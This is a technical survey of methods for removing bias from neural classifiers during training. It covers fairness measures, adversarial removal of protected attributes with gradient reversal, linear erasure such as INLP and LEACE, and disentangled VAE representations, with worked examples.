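# Debiasing Neural Classifiers During Training: Adversarial Removal, Disentanglement and Fairness Constraints Compared

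## What bias in a classifier is and how its removal is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a hair colour to a photograph of a face or an income bracket to a census record. Neural classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. They learn to use whatever in the inputs helps predict the label, including properties they should not rely on, which are called *bias attributes*. Some bias attributes describe a person, such as sex, race or age, and are also called *protected attributes*. Others are irrelevant cues, such as background colour. Debiasing a classifier means making it predict the label without relying on the bias attribute.

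High average accuracy can hide low accuracy on a particular group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. On new photographs, the network was right 94.8% of the time overall, but only 41.1% of the time for the combination of hair colour and sex it classified least accurately.

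Some notation makes the rest easier to state. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct label and $a$ for the bias attribute; in the simplest case $y$ and $a$ are each 0 or 1. The network has two parts. An *encoder* $f$ turns the input into a *representation* $z = f(x)$, which is a vector of numbers, and a decision layer $g$ turns the representation into a prediction $\hat{y} = g(z)$. *Standard training*, also known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts both parts to make the average error on the $n$ training examples small:

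$$\min_{f,g}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(f(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the prediction moves further from the label. The formula does not include the attribute $a$, so it does not penalise the network for using $a$. If colour and digit agree in 95 out of 100 training images, a network that uses only colour classifies 95 of them correctly.

Four datasets recur in the research on this problem:

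- Adult holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the bias attribute is usually sex.
- Folktables is the replacement that Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built from newer and much larger census surveys, with tasks on income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting.
- CelebA holds 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, with annotations such as hair colour and smiling.
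- Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits that researchers have tinted so that each digit mostly comes in its own colour.

A *bias-conflicting example* is a training example in which the usual link between label and attribute does not hold. In the coloured-digit images of *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023), these are the minority for which guessing from the colour gives the wrong digit. Only a network that recognises the digit can classify both these images and the majority correctly, so *Learning from Failure* (2020) reports accuracy on the bias-conflicting images separately.

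### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that leaving $a$ out of the input, known as "fairness through unawareness", fails because the other features contain redundant encodings, which can still be used to predict the attribute. Sharma (2026) points out in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that postcodes, surnames and occupations can all be redundant encodings in lending. Sometimes a single feature is enough to predict the attribute, and sometimes it takes a combination.

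How much information about a protected attribute remains in the rest of the data depends on the dataset. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from everything else in a dataset. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.68 for race in Folktables, 0.93 for sex in Adult, and 0.998 for sex in a collection of chest X-rays.

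Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the most revealing feature from the tabular datasets until the attribute was no longer predictable, which reduced the effect of training labels they had deliberately biased. But a feature that reveals the attribute often helps with the real task too, so removing it tends to lower accuracy. An X-ray has no columns to delete, and the information that reveals the patient's sex is spread across the same pixels that reveal the disease. This is a good reason to intervene in what the network computes from the input rather than in the input itself.

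### Unequal performance and dependence on the attribute

"Bias" in this literature covers two faults. A model may perform worse for one group than for another, as when a face recognition system makes more errors on women, or its predictions may depend on group membership, as when a loan model approves men more often. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers in *Fairness and Disentanglement* and found that the literature persistently confuses the two. Some papers cite evidence of one fault to motivate a method that treats the other.

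Their definitions are short. Let $d$ be any measure of performance that compares predictions with labels, such as accuracy or the true positive rate. The first fault is present if, for some $d$ and some pair of groups,

$$\big|\,d(\hat{y}, y \mid a=0) - d(\hat{y}, y \mid a=1)\,\big| > 0,$$

and the second is present if

$$\big|\,P(\hat{y} \mid a=0) - P(\hat{y} \mid a=1)\,\big| > 0.$$

Of the two faults, only unequal performance requires the true labels to measure. Li and colleagues count 415 papers, of which 253 address unequal performance. Among those on dependence, 246 treat a known attribute with *attribute labels* (annotations giving its value for each example), 8 treat a known attribute without labels, and 30 treat an unknown attribute. Another 25 papers are surveys. The figures add up to more than 415 because some papers address both faults. Work without attribute labels is therefore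 a small minority.

Li and colleagues built two artificial datasets to show that each fault can occur alone. In the first, one group made up 1% of the training data, and the best boundary between the labels was different for that group. The trained classifier did not use the attribute and gave positive predictions to a third of each group, but its accuracy was 100% for one group and 65% for the other. In the second, the label matched the attribute in 99% of the training examples. The classifier was 86% accurate for both groups but gave positive predictions to 36% of one and 65% of the other.

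The second demonstration shows one fault without the other only if performance means overall accuracy. Its test set had as many positive as negative examples in each group, so the published figures imply that the classifier found about 72% of the positive examples in one group and nearly all of them in the other. That difference counts as unequal performance under the review's definition, which allows any performance measure.

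Measures of bias can also disagree on real data. A simple model that Ding and colleagues trained on the Adult dataset was right for 92.7% of women and 85% of people overall, so women look favoured when bias is measured by accuracy. Few women in the data earn above the income threshold, so predicting "low income" for them is nearly always correct. On the same dataset, *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of debiasing methods, found that under standard training the rate of positive predictions was 16.7 percentage points lower for women than for men.

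### Measures of fairness

The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive, $P(y=1 \mid a)$. In Adult it is about 31% for men and 11% for women. The *demographic parity gap* compares positive predictions and ignores the true labels:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \big|\,P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=0) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=1)\,\big|$$

The *equalized odds gap* compares the groups separately among true positives and true negatives. With $\mathrm{TPR}_a = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, a)$ for the true positive rate and $\mathrm{FPR}_a = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=0, a)$ for the false positive rate,

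$$\Delta_{EO} = |\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1| + |\mathrm{FPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_1|.$$

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses this sum. Other work uses the average of the two differences, or the larger one, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, is based only on the true positive rates.

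*Worst-group accuracy* treats every combination of label and attribute as a group of its own and takes the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\min_{y',\,a'}\ P(\hat{y}=y \mid y=y',\, a=a')$$

The 41.1% for hair colour is a figure of this kind.

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for something, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A perfect classifier accepts exactly the qualified applicants. Its demographic parity gap is 20 points, because it accepts 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. Its equalized odds gap is zero, because it makes no errors in either group. Equal acceptance rates would require it to reject qualified people or accept unqualified ones, which would lower its accuracy. A classifier that accepts 40 qualified applicants from the first group and 40 random applicants from the second has equal acceptance rates, but on average only 12 of the 40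 it accepts from the second group are qualified.

| | Perfect classifier | Careless classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (first group / second group) | 50 / 30 | 40 / 40 |
| Demographic parity gap | 20 points | 0 |
| True positive rate | 100% / 100% | 80% / 40% |
| False positive rate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 40% |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 | 80 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 100% | 40% |

Hardt and colleagues make both of the objections to demographic parity shown in this table: the perfect classifier fails the criterion, while the careless one satisfies it. The perfect classifier also shows a limit of the review's second definition, because its predictions depend statistically on the attribute even though it may have used only qualifications that happen to be unevenly distributed. Similarly, the 16.7-point gap on Adult under standard training cannot by itself show whether the model relies on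 sex, since it is slightly smaller than the 20-point difference in base rates.

Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it takes the labels as the truth. Parraga, More and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*, give the example of university admissions. If past disadvantage has lowered one group's grades, a model that admits the same share of each group's students with good grades carries the disadvantage forward. Wrong labels do similar damage. When Ceccon and colleagues changed a fifth of women's positive labels in Adult's training data to negative, the difference in true positive rates rose from 8 to 21 points. They could see the rise because they left the test labels unchanged; with the same error there, part of the harm would have counted as correct prediction. The choice between the two gaps therefore depends largely on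 how far one trusts $y$.

### Leakage

The gaps describe decisions. A stricter test asks whether the attribute is still present in the representation, where another decision layer could find it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, run the test with an *attacker*: once the classifier has finished training, they freeze the encoder, compute $z$ for many examples and train a new network to predict $a$ from $z$. *Leakage* is then

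$$\text{leakage} = \text{attacker's accuracy on unseen examples} - \text{accuracy of guessing}.$$

Elazar and Goldberg report the attacker's raw accuracy. Guessing would be 50% accurate, so leakage is the reported accuracy minus 50 points. In one experiment, they trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets, using data in which sentiment was unrelated to the author's race. An attacker still predicted race with 64.5% accuracy, a leakage of 14.5 points. Standard training had preserved information about race that had no obvious use in the task.

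A short proof by Madras and colleagues ties leakage to fairness. Take any decision layer $g$ on top of $z$, and suppose it accepts group 0 more often than group 1. It can double as an attacker: guess "group 0" for everyone it accepts and "group 1" for everyone it rejects. Averaged over the two groups, the accuracy of these guesses is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_{DP}$. The best possible attacker does at least as well, and therefore

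$$\Delta_{DP} \le 2 \times \text{leakage to the best possible attacker},$$

with guessing at 50%. If no attacker can beat guessing by more than 5 points, no decision layer on that representation can have a demographic parity gap above 10 points, whatever its task. A similar bound holds for equalized odds if the attacker also sees $y$.

The bound applies to the best possible attacker. An attacker trained in practice may be a poor one, so its failure proves little. A gap of zero also doesn't show that the representation contains little information about $a$, because the decision layer may not use that information.

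An attacker can also predict the attribute from the output $\hat{y}$ alone. If the attacker guesses the first group for applicants the perfect classifier above accepts and the second group for those it rejects, the guesses are right for 50 + 70 of the 200 people, or 60%. The classifier therefore leaks 10 points above chance, even though it makes no errors. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) accounts for this by first measuring how well the true labels predict the attribute. In two image collections, the correct annotations of a picture predicted the gender of the main person in it about 68% of the time. The paper then counts only leakage beyond that level as amplification, after adjusting for the model's errors.

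### Changing the training, the data or the thresholds

Developers can reduce bias before, during or after training. Before training, they can collect or resample data so that the label and the attribute are no longer correlated. This leaves the learning procedure unchanged but may not remove enough bias. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, smaller, better balanced training sets reduced the information about gender in the labels faster than in the models. After training, developers can give each group its own threshold for a positive decision, as Hardt and colleagues propose. This needs no retraining, but it requires knowing each person's group when making the decision. It also leaves $z$ unchanged, so an attacker could recover as much about the attribute from it as before.

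Methods that act during training change the objective to penalize the network for using $a$. Most need attribute labels for the training examples but not for the people the trained model classifies. Some train the encoder against an *adversary*, a network trained alongside it to predict $a$ from the representation. Others aim at a *disentangled representation*, in which separate coordinates encode separate properties of the input, so that the decision layer need not use the coordinates that encode $a$. The rest add a fairness measure to the objective as a constraint or a penalty.

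## Adversarial removal of the protected attribute

Adversarial debiasing trains the encoder so that an adversary, a network trained to predict the protected attribute from the encoder's representation, performs badly. If the adversary cannot predict the attribute, the decision layer presumably cannot use it either. The strength of this inference depends on the quality of the adversary.

### The training procedure

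Besides the encoder $f$ and the decision layer $g$ there is now an adversary $h$, which takes the representation $z = f(x)$ and outputs a probability for each value of $a$. The task loss $L_y(f,g)$ is the classifier's average error on the labels, as in standard training. The adversary's loss $L_a(f,h)$ is its average error on the attribute. Both are usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the correct answer. The objective is

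$$\min_{f,g}\ \max_{h}\ \ L_y(f,g) - \lambda\, L_a(f,h)$$

The adversary appears only in the last term, so maximising over $h$ amounts to making $L_a$ as small as possible. The encoder appears in both terms. Its weights change so as to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. At $\lambda = 0$ this is standard training. Each batch of examples goes through three steps:

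1. The encoder computes $z$. From it the decision layer predicts $y$ and the adversary predicts $a$.
2. The decision layer's weights take a small step that lowers $L_y$, and the adversary's weights take a small step that lowers $L_a$.
3. The encoder's weights $\theta_f$ take a step with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

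The minus sign inside the bracket is essential, because with a plus sign training would lower $L_a$ by making the groups easier to tell apart. Standard software only minimises, so *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) placed a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves $z$ unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, when the software works out how each weight affects the losses, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the encoder. A single ordinary minimisation then updates all the weights. Developers discard the adversary after training.

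The layer has hardly changed since. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) attaches it to a language model and raises the weight from zero to measure how much performance drops with each gain in fairness.

### From domains to protected attributes

Gradient reversal was first developed for domain adaptation rather than fairness. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) wanted a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as film reviews, to work on another, unlabelled kind, such as book reviews. They built on a theorem that bounds the error on the new data by the sum of the error on the old data, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two apart, and terms for sample size and the lowest error a single classifier can reach on both. Their adversary therefore predicted which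 collection an example came from.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the domain with the protected attribute. They pointed out that an encoder can trivially satisfy the adversarial term by outputting the same $z$ for every input. The task loss discourages this. For representations meant to serve several tasks, they also penalized the error of a decoder that reconstructs $x$ from $z$. They alternated one update of the adversary with one update of the other networks.

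Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, moved the adversary from the representation to the classifier's output and changed the update itself. Let $W$ stand for all the classifier's weights. They move $W$ against the direction

$$\nabla_W L_y \;-\; \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_a}\!\nabla_W L_y \;-\; \alpha\,\nabla_W L_a, \qquad \mathrm{proj}_v\, u = \frac{u\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

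Here $\alpha$ plays the role of $\lambda$, and the projection is the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Suppose there are two weights, the task gradient is $(2,3)$, the adversary's gradient is $(1,0)$ and $\alpha = 1$. Without the projection, the direction is $(1,3)$. Moving against it lowers the first weight, which helps the adversary by lowering $L_a$. Subtracting the projection from the task gradient leaves $(0,3)$, and the last term changes this to $(-1,3)$. The step now raises $L_a$ while still lowering the task loss. For small steps, this holds however small $\alpha$ is.

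The projection has a drawback that the paper does not state explicitly. The remaining task gradient is perpendicular to the adversary's gradient, so the two can never cancel. With a fixed $\alpha$, the update is therefore zero only where both gradients vanish, and standard training could also have stopped at any such point. If fairness requires any loss of accuracy, training cannot settle at the fair solution. Zhang and colleagues shrank the steps in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps and let $\alpha$ grow as $\sqrt{t}$, but they still describe the method as "often touchy".

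### What the adversary receives

To target demographic parity, Zhang and colleagues give the adversary only the classifier's output, as a continuous score so that gradients can flow. To target equalized odds, they also give it the true label $y$. For equal opportunity, they train the adversary only on examples with the relevant label.

The perfect classifier of the previous section shows why it matters whether the adversary is given the true label. Without the label, the adversary can get some information about the group from the classifier's decisions, so training for parity pushes the classifier to become less accurate. When the adversary also receives the label, the decisions add no information because they are identical to it, and training does not change the classifier.

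On the Adult data, with logistic regression as the classifier, training for equalized odds reduced the equalized odds gap from 14.9 points to 1.6 and accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. Much of the narrowing consisted of new errors, according to the published error counts. The debiased classifier found 327 of the 590 high-earning women in the test set, up from 325, and 1,840 of the 3,256 high-earning men, down from 2,062. It also wrongly assigned a high income to 313 women, up from 120, though it made this error for fewer men than before.

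The classifier can also receive the protected attribute as an input, and this can help. In a toy problem from the same paper, an input $u$ is on average one unit higher in the group with $r = 1$ than in the group with $r = 0$. Standard training gave both inputs positive weights, roughly $0.7u + 0.7r$. Adversarial training for parity gave $0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6$, where the $-0.6r$ term cancels the first group's average advantage from $u$. This correction would have been impossible without $r$ as an input. However, such a model needs each person's group to make a decision.

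### A representation for other people's tasks

Madras and colleagues had a different situation in mind: a data owner passes representations on to a company whose task the owner does not know. Their method, LAFTR, therefore keeps the adversary on $z$. It also replaces cross-entropy with an absolute error averaged within each group $D_0$ and $D_1$, so that the adversary maximises

$$1 - \sum_{i\in\{0,1\}} \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{D_i} \big|h(z) - a\big|$$

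The proof in the previous section shows that the highest value an adversary can reach here is an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of every decision layer on $z$. Cross-entropy weights each group by its size, so on unbalanced data it can direct the adversary away from this gap. For equalized odds, the sum runs over the four combinations of group and label, and the adversary also takes $y$ as input.

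The same proof shows that the objective of an optimal adversary on the classifier's output equals that classifier's fairness gap. Training against this adversary therefore amounts to adding the gap to the loss as a penalty. The penalty does not limit the unfairness of other classifiers later built on $z$.

Madras and colleagues tested this on the insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over 70 as the protected attribute. They froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on top of it to predict ten medical conditions. The equalized odds gap was on average about 20% smaller than for classifiers trained directly on the records, and LAFTR had the smallest gap of five methods on seven of the ten tasks. An adversary on the output and a fairness penalty both transferred less well. The 20% reduction is modest, given that the method's theory covers every possible decision layer.

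Training a model to meet one fairness criterion does not ensure that it meets another. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) measured LAFTR on the Adult dataset. When trained for demographic parity, LAFTR had a demographic parity gap of 2.9 points and an equalized odds gap of 24.4. When trained for equalized odds, it had a demographic parity gap of 12.5 points and an equalized odds gap of 7.4.

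### The entropy term

A high loss for the adversary does not prove that the attribute is gone. If the adversary is confidently wrong, reversing its answers recovers the attribute. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, give a milder example in which the attribute has three possible values. The predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same loss when the first value is correct, but only the uniform one is uninformative. They therefore train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all values are equally probable.

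Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, combine this with gradient reversal. They start from the mutual information between attribute and representation, which is how much knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about $a$:

$$I(a;z) = H(a) - H(a\mid z)$$

$H(a)$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at $z$, and the data fix it. Lowering the information therefore means raising $H(a\mid z)$, the uncertainty that remains. Nobody can compute that directly, so the adversary's output probabilities $h_k(z)$ stand in for the true ones:

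$$\min_{f,g}\ \max_{h}\ \ L_y + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k h_k(z)\log h_k(z)\Big] - \mu L_a$$

The middle term is the negative entropy, which the encoder minimises while the adversary stays fixed, and $\mu$ weights the ordinary adversarial term. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained on images of bright dogs and dark cats and tested on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy was 75.0% with standard training, 83.6% with gradient reversal alone, 88.5% with their objective but without the reversal layer, and 90.3% with both.

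### Where the accuracy goes

Suppose that the encoder can keep or drop a feature, say a person's occupation. Keeping it lowers the task loss by 0.10. It also lowers the adversary's loss by 0.15, because occupation helps predict sex. Keeping the feature therefore changes the encoder's objective by

$$-0.10 + 0.15\lambda,$$

which is negative as long as $\lambda < 0.10/0.15 \approx 0.67$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the change is $-0.025$ and the feature stays. At $\lambda = 1$ it is $+0.05$, the feature goes, and the task loss rises by the full 0.10. The objective contains nothing about whether occupation is a legitimate reason for the prediction. Only the ratio counts.

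Two more invented features show what happens as $\lambda$ grows, if each contributes independently of the others:

| Feature | Lowers task loss by | Lowers adversary's loss by | Dropped once $\lambda$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Occupation | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Education | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 |

Training removes nearly pure proxies for the protected attribute early, with little loss of accuracy. After that, each further reduction in leakage removes information the classifier needs. An adversary trained for equalized odds also receives the true label, so it penalizes this information less. If the label already accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15, occupation adds only 0.06, and the threshold rises to 1.67.

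Roy and Boddeti observe that, in general, the encoder can reach the best value of both terms at once only when label and attribute are independent. Whether the lost 0.10 matters also depends on the test data. If the feature predicts the label only in the training set, as colour did for the dogs and cats, removing it raises test accuracy. Kim and colleagues found smaller gains when they removed age from a gender classifier, which they attributed to a real connection between age and gender in faces.

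### What an optimal adversary would guarantee

Imagine that the adversary is always the best possible one for the current encoder. Roy and Boddeti prove that it then outputs the true probability of $a$ given $z$. With cross-entropy, its loss is $H(a\mid z)$, or $H(a) - I(a;z)$. Putting this into the original objective gives

$$\min_{f,g}\ L_y + \lambda\, I(a;z) - \lambda H(a)$$

The last term is a constant, so the contest disappears and $\lambda$ becomes a price per unit of information about the attribute.

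If $z$ carries zero information about the protected attribute, it has the same distribution in both groups, and every decision layer on it has a demographic parity gap of zero. *FairITR* (2026), which applies the method to rules for choosing medical treatments, proves that equal distributions are the optimum of the game between encoder and adversary. But once the objective includes the task loss, even a perfect adversary does not guarantee a gap of zero at finite $\lambda$, because the encoder keeps any information about the attribute that lowers the task loss by more than it raises the $\lambda$-weighted penalty, such as occupation at $\lambda = 0.5$.

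Zhang and colleagues prove the matching result for outputs, which is that the chosen fairness criterion holds if the adversary is optimal and does no better with the prediction than without it. They also prove that training ends in such a state if it converges. The second proof requires the adversary's loss to be convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the classifier's, which they acknowledge is not true of most neural networks.

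### Why training falls short

A real adversary is never optimal. Its loss is at least $H(a\mid z)$, so it underestimates the information $z$ carries about $a$. Suppose occupation carries 0.15 of information about sex, but the adversary has found only 0.05. The encoder then drops occupation only if $\lambda$ exceeds 2, instead of 0.67, so it keeps occupation at $\lambda = 1$. The adversary may miss information because its network is too small, or because the encoder changes at every step and the adversary has to learn the new representation. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger adversary may uncover what one that is too small missed.

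Edwards and Storkey considered it unrealistic to train the adversary to its optimum before each encoder step. They also wrote that the encoder's gradients become weak when the adversary is too competent. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy exceeded 90% and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives the adversary five times the encoder's learning rate.

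Even a well-matched pair can go round in circles. Reduce the encoder to one weight $w$ and the adversary to one weight $u$, and let the encoder lower the product $wu$ while the adversary raises it. The updates are

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta u, \qquad u \leftarrow u + \eta w$$

The equilibrium is at $(0,0)$, but each round multiplies $w^2 + u^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the weights spiral outwards. Roy and Boddeti found similar rotation in a three-weight model when they held the task predictor's weight at zero, but their entropy version converged.

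Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, worked out when gradient reversal escapes this. Near an equilibrium, the weights feel a pull of strength $c$ towards it and a rotation of strength $r$ around it. If the rotation is stronger, training is stable only for learning rates

$$\eta < \frac{2c}{r^2 - c^2}$$

In their example, $c = 3$ and $r \approx 99$, which gives a limit of about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, ten times the result of its formula.) Their remedy is to average the gradient at the current weights with the gradient one step ahead. This raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% on a task that transfers from computer-generated images to real ones. They tested domains, not protected attributes, but the algorithm is the same. In their digit experiments, Adam was the least stable of the usual optimisers. Zhang's and Edwards's groups had both used it. *Learning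 Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) also treats the choice of optimiser as a stability problem, and adapts $\lambda$ during training.

At high $\lambda$, task performance can collapse. In the table above, $\lambda > 6$ removes every feature, so the classifier can only predict the base rate for everyone. Collapse can also occur at lower $\lambda$ because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The encoder can raise the current adversary's loss indefinitely, while predicting the base rate on a balanced two-way task gives a task loss of only about 0.69. LAFTR's absolute error and the entropy term are both bounded, which removes this particular cause of collapse.

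### Linear erasure

Some methods avoid adversarial training by leaving the encoder unchanged and removing directions from its output. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict $a$ from $z$, projects every $z$ onto the nullspace of the classifier's weights, and repeats because several directions may each partly reveal the attribute. The final transformation is the product of all the projections.

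Repeating the projection deletes many dimensions. When *LEACE* (2023) used 20 rounds of INLP to remove 18 grammatical categories from a language model's representations, this deleted 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the category more accurately than always guessing the most common one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection removes gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

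*LEACE* explains why one can be enough. It proves that no linear predictor of $a$ beats a constant guess, under any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when all groups have the same mean representation. Half of the proof is short. A linear score's average in a group depends only on that group's mean, so equal means give equal average scores. By Jensen's inequality, variation around the average can only raise a convex loss, so a constant does at least as well. The eraser that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change is

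$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W\big(z - \mathbb{E}[z]\big)$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, $P$ picks out the directions correlated with $a$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, $P$ covers at most one direction. The formula requires no adversary or learning rate. The older method RLACE is also linear, but it is adversarial. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor and a projection. RLACE removed gender almost as well as LEACE, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

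This guarantee does not ensure that a linear score accepts both groups at the same rate. Suppose the score is 0 for everyone in one group, while in the other it is +1 for three quarters and −3 for the rest. Both groups average 0, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts nobody from the first group and 75% of the second. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank one group above the other when their means are equal. Equalized odds compares groups among people with the same true label, and the group means for those people can differ even when the overall means are equal. A later method, SPLINCE, keeps the linear guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label, which protects accuracy but does not remove these differences between groups.

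In a test on short biographies, *LEACE* erased gender from a language model's representations and then predicted each person's profession from them. Erasure lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the typical difference in true positive rates between women and men from 19.8 points to 8.4. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the difference to 15.8 points.

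The guarantee does not cover nonlinear attackers, and the paper conjectures that no eraser can stop them in general without destroying useful information. It suggests building erasure into training, but leaves open whether the network would then encode the attribute nonlinearly.

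## Splitting the representation into task and bias parts

Unlike adversarial training, disentanglement lets the encoder keep information about the bias attribute, but confines it to known coordinates that a developer can withhold from the decision layer. Most disentanglement methods extend the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it.

### The variational autoencoder

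An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input $x$ from the representation $z$. Training requires no labels, since the input itself is the correct answer. In a *variational* autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate, and the decoder receives a random draw from the corresponding normal distributions. Write $q(z\mid x)$ for the distribution of these draws and $p(x\mid z)$ for the probability that the decoder assigns to the input. The loss is

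$$L_{\text{VAE}} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[-\log p(x\mid z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is small when the decoder gives the actual input a high probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Here it compares the encoder's output with a *prior* $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates.

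For one coordinate, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$. A coordinate that ignores the input has $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ and adds nothing to the loss. One that marks sevens with $\mu=2$ and all other digits with $\mu=-2$, at $\sigma=0.1$, adds about 3.8 for every image. The encoder therefore uses a coordinate only if this reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the divergence it adds.

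A variant called β-VAE multiplies the divergence by a factor above 1. Since the prior's coordinates are independent, a stronger pull towards the prior should make the encoder's coordinates more independent too. But it has a side effect, which is visible in a decomposition that Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, take from earlier work. Averaged over the data, the divergence equals

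$$I(x;z) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of the representation over the whole dataset. Multiplying the entire sum also penalises $I(x;z)$, the information that $z$ carries about the input, so reconstructions get worse. Only the middle term, the *total correlation*, measures dependence between coordinates. It compares their joint distribution with the one that would result from drawing each coordinate separately, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Suppose one coordinate records whether a digit is a seven and another whether it is red, each is a yes for half the images, and they agree 95% of the time. Their total correlation is 0.71 bits, out of a possible 1.

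FactorVAE, another variant, penalises the total correlation alone. Nobody can compute $q(z)$ exactly for a neural encoder, so FactorVAE estimates the penalty by shuffling. It takes the representations of a batch of images and permutes each coordinate separately across the batch. In the example, this produces as many green sevens as red ones. A *discriminator* $D$ then learns to output the probability that a vector is real rather than shuffled, and

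$$\text{total correlation} \approx \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}\right]$$

If the discriminator can do no better than 50% on every vector, the estimate is zero. The encoder's weights change to bring it there.

### FFVAE: removable coordinates

Independent coordinates are of little use for debiasing if nobody knows which of them holds the person's sex. Creager and colleagues' method, FFVAE ("flexibly fair VAE"), assigns the coordinates in advance. It splits the representation into a part $z_{\text{task}}$ and coordinates $b_1,\dots,b_k$, one for each protected attribute $a_1,\dots,a_k$. Training minimises

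$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x\mid z_{\text{task}},b)\; -\; \alpha\log p(a\mid b)\big]\\
&+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z_{\text{task}},b)\,\Big\|\,q(z_{\text{task}})\prod_j q(b_j)\Big)\; +\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_{\text{task}},b\mid x)\,\|\,p(z_{\text{task}},b)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Each batch goes through these steps:

1. The encoder computes a random draw for $z_{\text{task}}$ and, without noise, a number for each $b_j$.
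2. The decoder reconstructs the input from all of them together.
3. A sigmoid function turns each $b_j$ directly into a probability for $a_j$. The term weighted by $\alpha$ penalises wrong predictions.
4. A discriminator compares the real representations with shuffled ones, as in FactorVAE, to estimate the term weighted by $\gamma$. The shuffle moves $z_{\text{task}}$ as a block, so its coordinates may depend on one another but not on $b$.

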